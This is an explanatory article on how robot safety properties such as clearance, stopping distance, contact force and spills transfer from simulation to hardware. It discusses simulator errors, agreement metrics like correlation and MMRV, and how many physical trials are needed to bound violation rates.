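# How Safety Properties Transfer from Simulation to Physical Robots

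## What does it mean for a safety property to carry over from simulation to a robot?

Sim-to-real transfer means developing or testing a robot's control program in simulation and then running it on the physical robot. Most research on it concerns skill, such as whether a robot that learned to walk or grasp in simulation can still do so in the laboratory. Safety is a separate question because a robot can keep its skill after the transfer but start hitting things that it never hit in simulation.

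Engineers look for dangerous behaviour in simulation first because testing for it on hardware means creating the danger, such as heating a stove to see whether a robot will lay plastic on it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that such tests can endanger the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby, and calls hardware evaluation of safety "often simply infeasible". *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that physical damage is costly and hard to reverse, and that there are far too many dangerous situations for robots to learn safe behaviour mainly by failing in the real world. In a simulator, engineers can stage a rare accident on demand and repeat it many times.

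### Policies and simulated worlds

A policy is the program, often a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put a snack bar into a lunch bag, and outputs one second of motion at a time for a pair of robot arms, at 50 commands per second. A policy that turns images and written instructions into robot actions is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

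A policy can run in several kinds of simulated world. One is a physics simulator, which computes motion and contact from explicit equations and renders the sensor readings. MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, solves an optimisation problem at every time step and treats the rule that solid bodies cannot overlap as a soft constraint, so simulated objects sink into each other slightly. This does no harm in many tasks, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026), but in tight-fitting assembly a simulated part may slide into place where the real one would jam.

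A digital twin is a simulation of one particular robot or site, updated with measurements so that it keeps matching the real one. In *Real-is-Sim*, Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a digital twin of a table on which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block. Sixty times a second, their software compares images from real cameras with its own rendering of the scene and converts the mismatch into small artificial forces that move the simulated block towards the real block's position.

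A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings, rather than built from hand-written equations of motion, to predict what the robot will observe after an action. The Gemini Robotics Team made theirs by further training Veo 2, a Google video generator, on robot data. Given the current images from four cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions, it generates the video that the cameras would record. Such a model can cover cloth, liquids and clutter that are tedious to model by hand, but its mistakes are harder to trace. An engineer can usually trace an error in a physics simulator to a wrong parameter or a missing mechanism, whereas in a learned model, as *Physical AI* notes, the error is spread across the network's weights.

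### Safety as a condition on the whole run

Consider a mobile arm, a single robot arm on a wheeled base, that clears cups and dishes in an office kitchen while people come and go. Its operator sets five requirements. The arm must stay at least 0.5 m from people, stop in time when somebody steps into its path, keep the force of any contact below a limit, avoid spilling what it carries, and not touch hazardous objects such as a bottle of bleach.

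Each requirement is a safety property, a condition that the robot's whole course of motion must satisfy. The formal definition comes from computer science. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some finite number of steps i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation β, form a run that is also outside P. Informally, they say that some "bad thing" never happens, and that if it does happen, there is an identifiable point at which it does. Coffee on the floor is a bad thing in this sense, because the run has violated the property even if the arm goes on to load the dishwasher perfectly.

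Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, and prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Bring the cup to the dishwasher without spilling," for example, combines the safety property of never spilling with the liveness property of eventually reaching the dishwasher. "The arm eventually stops" is a liveness property, because no finite stretch of motion can refute it. Adding a deadline, such as half a second after a person enters the arm's path, makes it a safety property, because an arm still moving at the deadline has violated it.

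A safety violation happens at a definite moment, so a small program can detect it. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) translates rules such as "once the robot has gripped an object, the grip must stay steady until release" into monitors with a handful of internal states. The monitor for this rule starts in a waiting state, moves to a second state while the robot holds the object, and returns to the first after a clean release. If the grip becomes unsteady before release, the monitor enters a state that records the violation. Other rules in the paper cover faults that an inspection of the final scene would miss, such as touching a clean bowl after handling raw food.

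Task success measures only whether the robot reaches the goal, so *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, also scores whether each trial breaks the safety condition. The success rate is the sum of a safe-success rate and an unsafe-success rate. The violation rate is the share of all trials that break the condition, including those that fail to reach the goal.

In practice, a policy's success rate does not show how often it violates the safety specification. Peng and colleagues ran VLAs on 200 simulated household tasks, with monitors that recorded violations without stopping the run. Among the policies they had trained further on safe demonstrations of these tasks, between 6 and 21% of successful runs violated the safety specification before reaching the goal. Two of these policies, versions of the VLAs π0 and π0.5, succeeded in 32.0 and 31.8% of runs, but their violation rates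 were 23.8 and 17.5%.

A robot can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, because a safety property, as formally defined, can never require that something happen. The same VLAs without the extra training avoided violations in 78 to 83% of runs but completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of those violation-free runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it violated the specification 30 to 54% of the time.

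Peng and colleagues treat the overall violation rate as the product of two numbers, the share of runs in which the robot engages with the task and the violation rate within those runs. The overall rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the engagement rate. For π0.5, training raised engagement from 41 to 84% and cut violations among engaged runs from 54 to 21%, so the overall violation rate fell from about 22 to about 18%. For π0, the violation rate among engaged runs also fell, but the robot engaged so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8%.

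The five requirements for the mobile arm also involve different kinds of safety. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds: physical (harm to people, objects or the robot), procedural (the order and preconditions of steps), operational (not continuing when autonomous operation is no longer justifiable) and semantic (hazardous or misunderstood instructions and goals). Contact force is a matter of physical safety, while leaving the bleach alone is largely a matter of semantic safety, because the arm has to recognise the bottle and understand the consequences of moving it.

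### Where simulation and reality differ

The reality gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the physical robot does. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. A policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. If the reward measures only task progress, the performance gap can be zero even when the rate of safety violations differs between simulation and reality.

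The reality gap has several parts, and each can appear without the others.

Sensing is one part of the gap between simulation and reality. Simulators often give depth cameras ideal measurements, or add random noise of a fixed size. Real noise depends on motion, temperature and surface, and real depth cameras lose data on shiny or transparent objects, which are common in kitchens. More realistic simulated images narrow this part of the gap but not the others.

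The robot's own dynamics and delays can also differ from the simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues report that most simulators assume a motor produces torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, gears have play, and a battery's voltage sags under load, which reduces the torque available for a sudden movement. Hidden filters and current limits alter the commands further. Laboratories also often add protective mechanisms to the physical machine, such as virtual walls, that the simulation lacks. These can make the real robot safer, but the policy may perform badly around them because it never encountered them in training.

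Contact is hard to compute because materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. To keep simulation fast, programmers replace all this with point contacts, simplified friction and idealised springs. As a result, a grip that holds in the simulator may slip on the physical robot. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with a robot hand, lists contact physics among four gaps between simulation and reality, alongside perception and motor behaviour.

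Objects and scenes introduce their own errors, because simulated rooms tend to be tidy and simulated objects simplified. *Physical AI* gives the example of a fleet of robots that open office-kitchen drawers. At one site the pulls keep stalling, but in a reconstruction of the scene the simulated robot approaches the drawer in the same way and opens it easily. The real pulls stall because the drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks, and no adjustment to the model of the robot would have revealed them.

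The last part is human behaviour. Simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, and a policy can exploit this. If every simulated person steps aside for the arm, no test will show what the arm does when somebody stands still reading a phone.

These errors compound. A small mistake early in a run puts the robot in a situation its training did not cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. A safety property must hold for the whole run, so one such departure is enough to violate it.

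### Four claims of increasing strength

Somebody who asserts that a safety property "transfers" may mean any of four things:

1. **Recurrence:** an unsafe behaviour that appears in simulation also appears on the physical robot.
2. **Ranking agreement:** simulation and hardware put policies, or test conditions, in the same order from safest to least safe.
3. **Rate agreement:** simulation and hardware give the same violation rate, within a stated tolerance.
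4. **Proved bound:** a proof shows that violations on the physical robot are impossible, or rarer than a stated limit, under assumptions that the robot actually meets.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next.

Recurrence is the easiest to show, because one example is enough. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace, ran policies in their world model from those images, and reproduced some of the resulting unsafe behaviours on the real robot. A developer can learn from such a result that a weakness is real, but not how often it occurs. Behaviours that never appeared in the simulation may still appear on the robot.

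In hardware trials by Peng and colleagues, unsafe behaviours carried over from simulation more clearly than violation rates did. The trials compared three policies in four settings, with 30 runs per policy and setting in simulation and another 30 on a physical arm. The same unsafe behaviours appeared in both, including one policy's habit of knocking an object over before opening a drawer. The policies also ranked in the same order in simulation and on hardware in all four settings, but by safe-success rate, which mixes safety with competence. For violation rate alone, the correlation between simulation and hardware was 0.09, where 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together. The order in simulation held on hardware in only two of six comparisons. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurement, since the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated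 ones and a human operator, rather than the automatic monitor, judged the physical runs. Still, the agreement on safe-success rate did not mean that simulation and hardware agreed on safety.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. Suppose three policies bring the mobile arm too close to people in 1, 2 and 3% of simulated runs, and in 10, 20 and 30% of real ones. The ranking and correlation are perfect, but the simulator understates the danger tenfold. It would be useful for choosing among the policies but not for deciding whether any of them is safe enough to use in the kitchen. Real simulators show the same pattern for task success. The Veo world model ranked eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. Abou-Chakra and colleagues found that their digital twin preserved the order of four training stages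 of a policy, although absolute performance could differ.

An operator needs rate agreement to estimate how often something will go wrong. It holds for the policies and conditions in which someone has measured it. *Physical AI* notes that recordings engineers used to fit a simulator cannot also show that the fit is accurate, so the measurements must be new. Even perfect agreement does not rule out a failure. If the arm spills nothing in a thousand simulated runs and a thousand real ones, the rates agree, but the arm may still spill coffee on the next run.

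A proved bound covers even untested runs, provided that its assumptions hold. For example, a proof that the mobile arm always stops in time might assume a maximum braking delay and a maximum walking speed for people nearby. In simulation, both assumptions hold by construction. On the physical robot, someone has to measure the braking delay repeatedly as the brakes wear, and the speed assumption fails if someone nearby runs.

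## Why do some safety properties depend more on the simulator than others?

A wrong braking delay can invalidate a simulated test of whether the mobile arm stops in time, but it makes no difference to whether the arm recognises a bottle of bleach. Each of the arm's five requirements relies on different parts of the simulator:

| Requirement | Parts of the simulator it relies on most | What an error there does |
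|---|---|---|
| Stay 0.5 m from people | Shapes, positions, localisation | Shifts the clearance by about the size of the error |
| Stop in time | Delay, braking | Lengthens the stop, more so at high speed |
| Limit contact force | Impact speed, mass, stiffness, contact solver | Changes the peak force even if the motion looks right |
| Avoid spills | Friction, grip force, fluids | Lets a cup hold in simulation that slips in reality |
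| Leave hazardous objects alone | Object appearance, camera images, wording of instructions | Leaves mistakes of recognition untested |

### Clearance and stopping distance

Clearance depends on geometry and on localisation, the robot's estimate of where it and the people around it are. Errors in these add up, so if the estimate of the arm's position is off by 3 cm and the estimate of a person's position is off by 5 cm, the true clearance can be 8 cm smaller than the calculated one.

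Simulated tests often leave out errors in sensing and geometry. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators tend to idealise position and motion sensors and to check for collisions using simplified shapes. If the simplified shape omits a tray that sticks out 4 cm, the simulator overstates every clearance on that side by 4 cm. But as long as the arm touches nobody, clearance doesn't depend on contact physics, so a clearance result can hold on hardware even if the simulator computes forces badly.

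Stopping in time adds two more quantities, delay and braking. An arm that moves at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a will travel a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance covered at full speed before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s and the simulator uses a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s². The stopping distance is then 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 m. If the real delay is 0.2 s and the real arm decelerates at 1.5 m/s², the distance is 0.20 + 0.33 = 0.53 m. At half the speed, the same two errors add 7 cm instead of 18 cm, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

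Delays accumulate along the whole chain from camera to motor. Aljalbout and colleagues add that real robots lose data packets, and that engineers often make a robot slow gradually to a halt when the loss persists, a behaviour that simulators almost never include. The robot's safety settings also matter. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) lists two safety presets for the UR10e, a robot arm designed to work near people. One allows a stopping distance of up to 0.3 m and the other up to 2 m, so a simulation of the arm under the stricter preset is weak evidence of how it would behave under the looser one.

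A larger clearance can absorb the error. Suppose the arm is required to stop 0.5 m from a person who stands still. The simulated arm has to start braking at 0.85 m, but the real arm would come to rest 0.32 m from the person if it started there, so it has to start 0.19 m earlier. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.5 m/s, the stopping time also matters. The simulated arm takes 0.6 s to stop and the real one 0.87 s, so the person covers 0.9 m in simulation and 1.3 m in reality. The extra margin must then be 0.59 m, about three times as large.

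### Peak contact force

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets force limits for each region of the body. It treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain in their derivation. One mass is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring is the tissue. When they collide at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then, the spring has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

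μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part. A spring of stiffness k that exerts a force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v·√(μk)

A table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for hands and fingers as an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N. The limit doubles to 280 N for contacts shorter than half a second. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload, so an empty arm with 20 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 10 kg. The reduced mass of the arm and hand is then 0.57 kg, and at 1 m/s the arm hits the hand with a peak force of 206 N, which is below the 280 N limit for brief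 contact.

Peak force is proportional to the square root of contact stiffness, so if the real contact is four times as stiff as the simulated one, the real peak force is 412 N, twice the simulated value and far over the limit. Force is directly proportional to impact speed, so a braking-model error that changes the impact speed changes the force by the same proportion.

The robot's mass affects the force of a collision much more when the hand can't move. A free hand is so light that doubling the robot's effective mass raises the force by only 1.4%. If the arm traps the hand against a table, the hand can't recoil, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 10 kg. The force at 1 m/s is then 866 N, and doubling the robot's mass raises it by 41%. A simulator with the wrong payload can therefore predict the force on a free hand almost correctly and still be far off for a trapped hand.

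All of these figures come from the two-mass model, and measurements show how rough it is. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of 934 impacts in which two robot arms moved down onto a force sensor as stiff as the specification's model of a hand. The impact force varied by more than 100% within the workspace and was higher near the robot's base and at lower heights. The specification's formula does not include position, so it overestimated the force in some places and grossly underestimated it in others.

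The robot's reaction to the impact also matters. In these experiments, the UR10e sprang back from the sensor, while the other arm, a KUKA LBR iiwa, kept oscillating against it. The manufacturers' control software is proprietary, so a simulator can't easily reproduce these reactions. Padding matters too. In their 2022 experiments, Svarny and colleagues found that a soft skin on the robot reduced the force of brief impacts by about 40%.

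Engineers can measure the stiffness instead of assuming it. For *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), researchers pressed a robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin, recorded how force rose with indentation, and adjusted the simulated body to match. They had no measurements for the upper arm, so they reused the forearm's values. They use the upper-arm results only to compare policies, which is sensible because force depends strongly on stiffness.

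### How physics engines compute contact

A simulator's physics engine computes motion in steps of a few milliseconds, and two solid bodies may overlap at the end of a step. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engines differ in removing this overlap. MuJoCo removes it gradually, over a time constant of several steps. PhysX, the engine in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to an adjustable maximum speed.

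A softer contact lowers the peak force of a collision by spreading the same impulse over a longer time. Stopping a cup of mass m and speed v takes a total impulse (force multiplied by time) of mv, however soft the contact is. MuJoCo's default time constant is 20 ms, while *FoLaSim* (2026) uses 5 ms for its simulated contact tasks. For the same impact, the shorter setting gives about four times the peak force, because the force scales with mv divided by the time constant. With either setting, the cup ends up standing on the table, so a check of the final scene counts a success.

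A time constant also makes force depend on mass differently from a spring. MuJoCo normalises contact by mass, as *FoLaSim* notes, so a heavier object gets a proportionally stiffer contact. Doubling the mass doubles the peak force, whereas a spring of fixed stiffness would raise it by only 41%. An engineer who tunes the contact to match a measured force for a light cup will therefore get the wrong force for a heavy pot.

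Zhou and colleagues found cases where contact was unphysical but the success rate barely changed. LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that runs on MuJoCo, comes with 2,000 stored starting states. In 650 of them, objects start up to 38 mm inside the floor or the table, and the engine pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s before the policy acts. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the runs that started this way and in 94.8% of the others. But a monitor that recorded impact forces from the first time step could report violations that the robot did not cause.

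PhysX produced more violent errors. In one task of another benchmark, RoboTwin, a robot puts a can into a basket with thin walls. A fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection sometimes caused it to report an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the wall when the two weren't touching. The engine removed this overlap in one step, which in one run threw the can out at 22 m/s. A thrown can may land back in the basket, and 16 runs with such an error still counted as successes. The false contacts disappeared with a smaller threshold.

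Even within one engine, contact forces can depend on the integrator, the numerical method that advances the motion from step to step. *GS-Playground* (2026) simulated a robot hand lifting and holding an object, and compared the upward contact force with the object's weight. The force oscillated strongly with MuJoCo's Euler integrator but stayed close to the weight with another of MuJoCo's integrators at the same time step. If the hand kept hold of the object in both cases, a success rate would not show this difference. The test compared the simulated force with theory and involved no physical robot.

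*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compthe motion of real blocks, balls, cloth and foam, recorded with infrared cameras, with the same experiments rebuilt in three simulators: Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. The paper reports each simulator's error as a multiple of the typical deviation of one real trial from the average of all the real trials. For a metal block sliding down a slope, Isaac Sim and Genesis had errors of about 0.6, smaller than the ordinary variation between real trials. For a bouncing rubber ball, the best of the three simulators had an error of 15.6.

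The simulators were also inaccurate on Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls that pass on momentum when they collide. Isaac Sim reproduced 20% of the momentum transfer measured on the real cradle, the Newton simulator reproduced 26%, and Genesis produced no valid run. The simulators used measured material properties but otherwise default settings, so tuning might reduce the errors. Still, the results suggest that a simulator can be reliable for sliding but not for impacts.

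Direct comparisons of contact force are scarcer. *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) compares a robot finger in MuJoCo with the physical one as each taps a surface three times under the same commands. The two force curves had different shapes and differed by 5.3 N (root mean square). This is thin evidence, since it comes from one finger and one sequence of taps, but it led the researchers to train their force estimator on real measurements.

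*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robot tasks, models contact in detail. Its developers suggest using measures such as impact impulse, peak pressure and accumulated slip to tell whether a robot completed a task gently or harmfully, but they have not yet compared any of the simulator's results with results from a physical robot.

### Slipping and spilling

Fingers that grip an object from the sides can hold it only if the friction coefficient is at least the object's weight divided by the total force with which they press on it. A full 0.4 kg cup weighs 3.9 N, so if the fingers press with a total of 10 N, the coefficient must be at least 0.39. If the simulator uses 0.5 but the real cup is wet and has a coefficient of 0.3, an arm that never drops the cup in simulation will drop it every time in reality.

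A default rule in MuJoCo can lead to this mistake. When two surfaces with different friction coefficients touch, the engine uses the larger one. If an engineer assigns 0.8 to the rubber fingers and 0.3 to the wet cup, MuJoCo simulates the grip with 0.8. The engine might still compute sliding accurately for that coefficient, as Wang and colleagues found for the metal block. But they had measured the friction of their objects beforehand, which nobody does for every cup in an office kitchen, wet or dry.

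Predicting spills also requires a model of the liquid, which many robot simulators lack. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents software that estimates damage to objects from forces, heat and liquids in two simulated household environments. The software covers liquid damage in only one, OmniGibson, because the other does not simulate fluids. The GAUGE experiments don't cover fluids, so they don't show whether simulated coffee spills when real coffee would.

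While the arm brakes steadily at 2 m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts by about 11.5 degrees. In a cup 8 cm across, this raises the coffee by about 8 mm at the front edge, so it spills if the cup is filled to within 8 mm of the rim. Sloshing after a sudden stop can raise it further. A simulator that treats the full cup as a solid object will miss the spill and report a safe stop, even if it models braking perfectly.

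### Hazardous objects

Whether a robot leaves the bleach alone depends mostly on whether it recognizes the bottle and understands its instructions, and hardly at all on contact physics. The parts of the simulator that matter are the bottle's shape and label, the lighting, any objects that block the view of the bottle, and the range of instructions in the test.

A simulator can also bypass perception by giving the policy the position of every object. Balaji and colleagues gave their policies object positions instead of camera images, both when training them to shelve a box and pour water and when testing them on a physical arm. This is a reasonable way to study careful movement, but it can't show whether a robot would mistake bleach for lemonade. Once the robot has identified the bottle correctly, keeping the arm away from it is a matter of clearance, where the errors are small and additive,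 as before.

### Thresholds, rare events and margins

A safety property sets a threshold on quantities that vary smoothly, so a small error can turn a pass into a violation. Suppose a hand appears 0.40 m in front of a robot arm moving at 1 m/s. With the simulator's values for delay and braking, the arm stops after 0.35 m, short of the hand. With the real values, it reaches the hand at 0.63 m/s, and the contact model predicts a peak force of 130 N. Because the simulated run contains no contact, a reviewer wouldn't think to check the force.

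Damage models also have thresholds. In OOPSIEVERSE, an object takes mechanical damage only when the load on it exceeds a minimum, which is higher for sturdy objects than for fragile ones. The VLA GR00T opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without damage in only 4%. If the simulator overstated the contact forces somewhat, the 4% figure could be far too low even if the 92% figure is right.

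The rate of rare violations is even more sensitive to simulator error. Suppose the simulated arm's smallest distance from a person follows a bell curve across runs, with an average of 0.62 m and a standard deviation of 4 cm. The limit of 0.5 m is three standard deviations below the average, so the arm violates it in about 0.13% of runs. If the real arm comes 4 cm closer on average, the limit is only two standard deviations away, and the violation rate is 2.3%, about 17 times as high. The average clearance has changed by only 6%, and the share of cups that reach the dishwasher probably hasn't changed. The effect is greater for rarer events. If the limit had been four standard deviations away, the same shift would have multiplied the violation rate by 43.

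Measured impact forces also vary widely. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) measured 60 impacts of a real robot at 0.4 m/s and found an average force of 98 N, with a spread of ±44 N. The average was below the 140 N limit, but by less than the spread, so an operator can't tell from the average alone how many impacts exceeded the limit.

The usual remedy is a conservative margin, which lets the simulator be inaccurate as long as its error stays smaller than the margin. The stopping arm gets this margin by starting its stop earlier, while contact force is kept within limits by moving more slowly. Because force is proportional to speed and to the square root of stiffness, halving the speed compensates for a fourfold underestimate of stiffness.

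Experiments on hardware support this approach within the conditions they covered. Svarny and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula to their measurements that predicts force from speed and position. The formula underestimated the measured forces by at most 9.3%, so adding 10% to every prediction was enough for these two arms and this direction of impact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) tested a runtime shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that could break a safety property. This particular shield limits the force of collisions with people. No measured force exceeded its limit in tests covering body parts of different stiffness and several tools on the end of the arm.

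Safety margins slow robots down, however. Zanella and colleagues calculated safe speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. If the robot can detect that it could hit only a person's chest, and that the person is free to recoil, it can move at about 1.5 m/s. If it can't detect which body part is in the way or whether the person could be trapped, it has to allow for a trapped face and slow down to about 0.1 m/s.

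Increasing one safety margin can also reduce another. A firmer grip keeps a wet cup from slipping but may crush a paper one. If the mobile arm brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2, the coffee rises half as far up the side of the cup, but the stopping distance at 1 m/s grows from 0.35 to 0.60 m, even with the simulator's optimistically short delay.

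## How is agreement between simulator and robot measured, and how many physical trials does it take?

Engineers need to measure a simulator's error before they can be sure a safety margin covers it. They do this with paired trials, in which they set up a scene for the physical robot, copy its starting conditions into the simulator, run the same policy in both and compare the results. Repeating this for several policies gives real and simulated outcome rates for each one.

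### Correlation, ranking and gap

Suppose three policies for the mobile arm, A, B and C, get the cup into the dishwasher in 80, 60 and 40% of physical trials, but in 50, 30 and 35% of simulated ones. Three measures are commonly used to quantify how well the simulated success rates agree with the physical ones.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a rising straight line. If R_i is the real rate of policy i, S_i is its simulated rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies, then

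r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √( Σ(R_i − R̄)² · Σ(S_i − S̄)² )

An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. In the example, the numerator is 300 and the two sums in the denominator are 800 and 216.7, so r = 300/√(800 × 216.7) = 300/416 = 0.72.

Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures errors of order. (A "rank violation" here has nothing to do with breaking a safety property.) Whenever the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the error counts as the difference between their real rates. MMRV takes the worst such error for each of the n policies and averages them:

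MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · 1[(S_i < S_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j)]

The last factor is 1 if the order in simulation differs from the order in reality, and 0 otherwise. The simulator in the example swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.20. The worst errors are 0 for A and 0.20 each for B and C, so MMRV, where lower is better, is 0.40/3 = 0.13.

The mean absolute gap is the average distance between each real rate and its simulated counterpart:

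gap = (1/n) Σ|R_i − S_i|

Here the distances are 30, 30 and 5 points, so the gap is about 22 points.

Correlation and MMRV can both be perfect even when every simulated rate is too low, and only the gap shows this error. A simulator that returned 60% for every policy would have a gap of only 13 points, but it would be useless for choosing among them.

The first measure to come into use was correlation, which *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), a study of navigation robots, introduced as the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. The paper argues that researchers can't use a simulator with a low coefficient to choose between models, even if policies trained in it do well on real robots, because an improvement in simulation could help or hurt performance in reality. It also suggests tuning the simulator's settings to raise the coefficient.

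MMRV comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot-arm set-ups, and compared it with the physical arms over about 1,500 trials. They wanted the simulator to reproduce the relative performance of the policies, not their real success rates, and found Pearson correlation a poor guide to this. It penalises a simulator that ranks the policies correctly if the simulated and real success rates are related by a curve instead of a straight line. And when policies perform almost equally well in reality, a little noise in the real trials can change the correlation drastically. Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks, avoids the first problem but treats a swap between policies one point apart the same as a swap between policies 40 points apart.

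Researchers still report all of these. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, computes both correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, along with MMRV. Pooling tasks gives more data points, but the correlation can then be high because some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality. Sixteen points also leave the correlation uncertain. If it came out at 0.9, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.97. With three policies, as in the example above, the usual formula gives no interval. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, calculates that distinguishing two correlations that differ by 0.1 takes about 457 pairs.

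Good agreement for one policy also doesn't guarantee good agreement for another. *AutoEval* (2025) presents a system that tests policies on real robot arms with almost no human help, and compares its results with SIMPLER's. The results sometimes matched well, as they did for opening a drawer, but one policy put an eggplant in a sink in 47 of 50 real trials and only 6 of 50 simulated ones.

If running the policy on hardware would be dangerous, engineers can replay recorded motions in simulation instead. Li and colleagues sent recorded commands to the simulated arm, averaged the distance between its gripper's positions and the recorded ones, and adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping to reduce that distance. The average is the wrong summary for a safety property, because an average error of 1 cm could include a 6 cm error as the arm passes a person. A clearance test needs the largest error.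 A replay also can't show how the policy would have reacted, because the policy isn't running.

### A separate comparison for each property

Researchers developed these measures for task success. They also work for violation rates, but only if each safety property is compared separately. In hardware trials by Peng and colleagues, success rates in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.91, but violation rates had almost no correlation.

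Combining safety properties into a single violation rate can hide simulator errors that cancel out. Suppose the simulated arm spills something in 6% of runs and comes too close to a person in another 1%, while the real arm spills in 1% and comes too close in another 6%. Both have a total violation rate of 7%, so the measured gap between simulator and robot is zero. An operator who trusted the simulator because of this result would focus on preventing spills, even though the real arm comes too close to people far more often than it spills.

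Low violation rates also make MMRV misleadingly low. If three policies violate a property in 1, 2 and 3% of real trials and the simulator ranks them in reverse order, MMRV is only 0.017 because the real rates are so close together. That value would count as excellent for success rates. If the simulator finds no violations for any policy, Pearson correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

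Errors can also cancel within a single property, because its violation rate is the engagement rate times the violation rate once engaged. Suppose the simulated arm engages with the task in 40% of runs and spills in 25% of those, while the real arm engages in 80% and spills in 12.5% of those. Both spill in 10% of all runs, even though the simulated engagement rate is half the real one and the simulated spill rate once engaged is double. If the developers then improve the policy so that it always engages, the overall rates no longer match, because the simulated arm spills in 25% of runs and the real arm in 12.5%.

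The split can also help locate a fault. If the arm engages in 50% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones, but spills in 20% of engaged runs in both, the overall spill rates are 10% in simulation and 18% on the real robot. In this case, the simulator may model gripping and carrying adequately, and the gap may arise because the policy engages less often when given rendered images.

The right definition of engagement depends on the safety property. Peng and colleagues count a run as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task, and they don't count earlier violations against the policy. This works for spills and knocked-over objects but not for clearance, because the arm can come within 0.5 m of a person before touching anything. For clearance, counting from the arm's first movement would make more sense.

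### What a small number of trials can show

Physical trials are slow, and most teams run few of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Of the 113 papers on robot hands in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report physical experiments, and 19 of those don't give the number of trials. Among the papers that give the number of trials per condition, the most common number is 10.

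Suppose the real arm completes 30 trials without a single violation. If its true violation rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

At 95% confidence, then, the arm may still violate the property in up to 9.5% of runs. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n clean trials is about 3/n:

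| Trials without a violation | Highest violation rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

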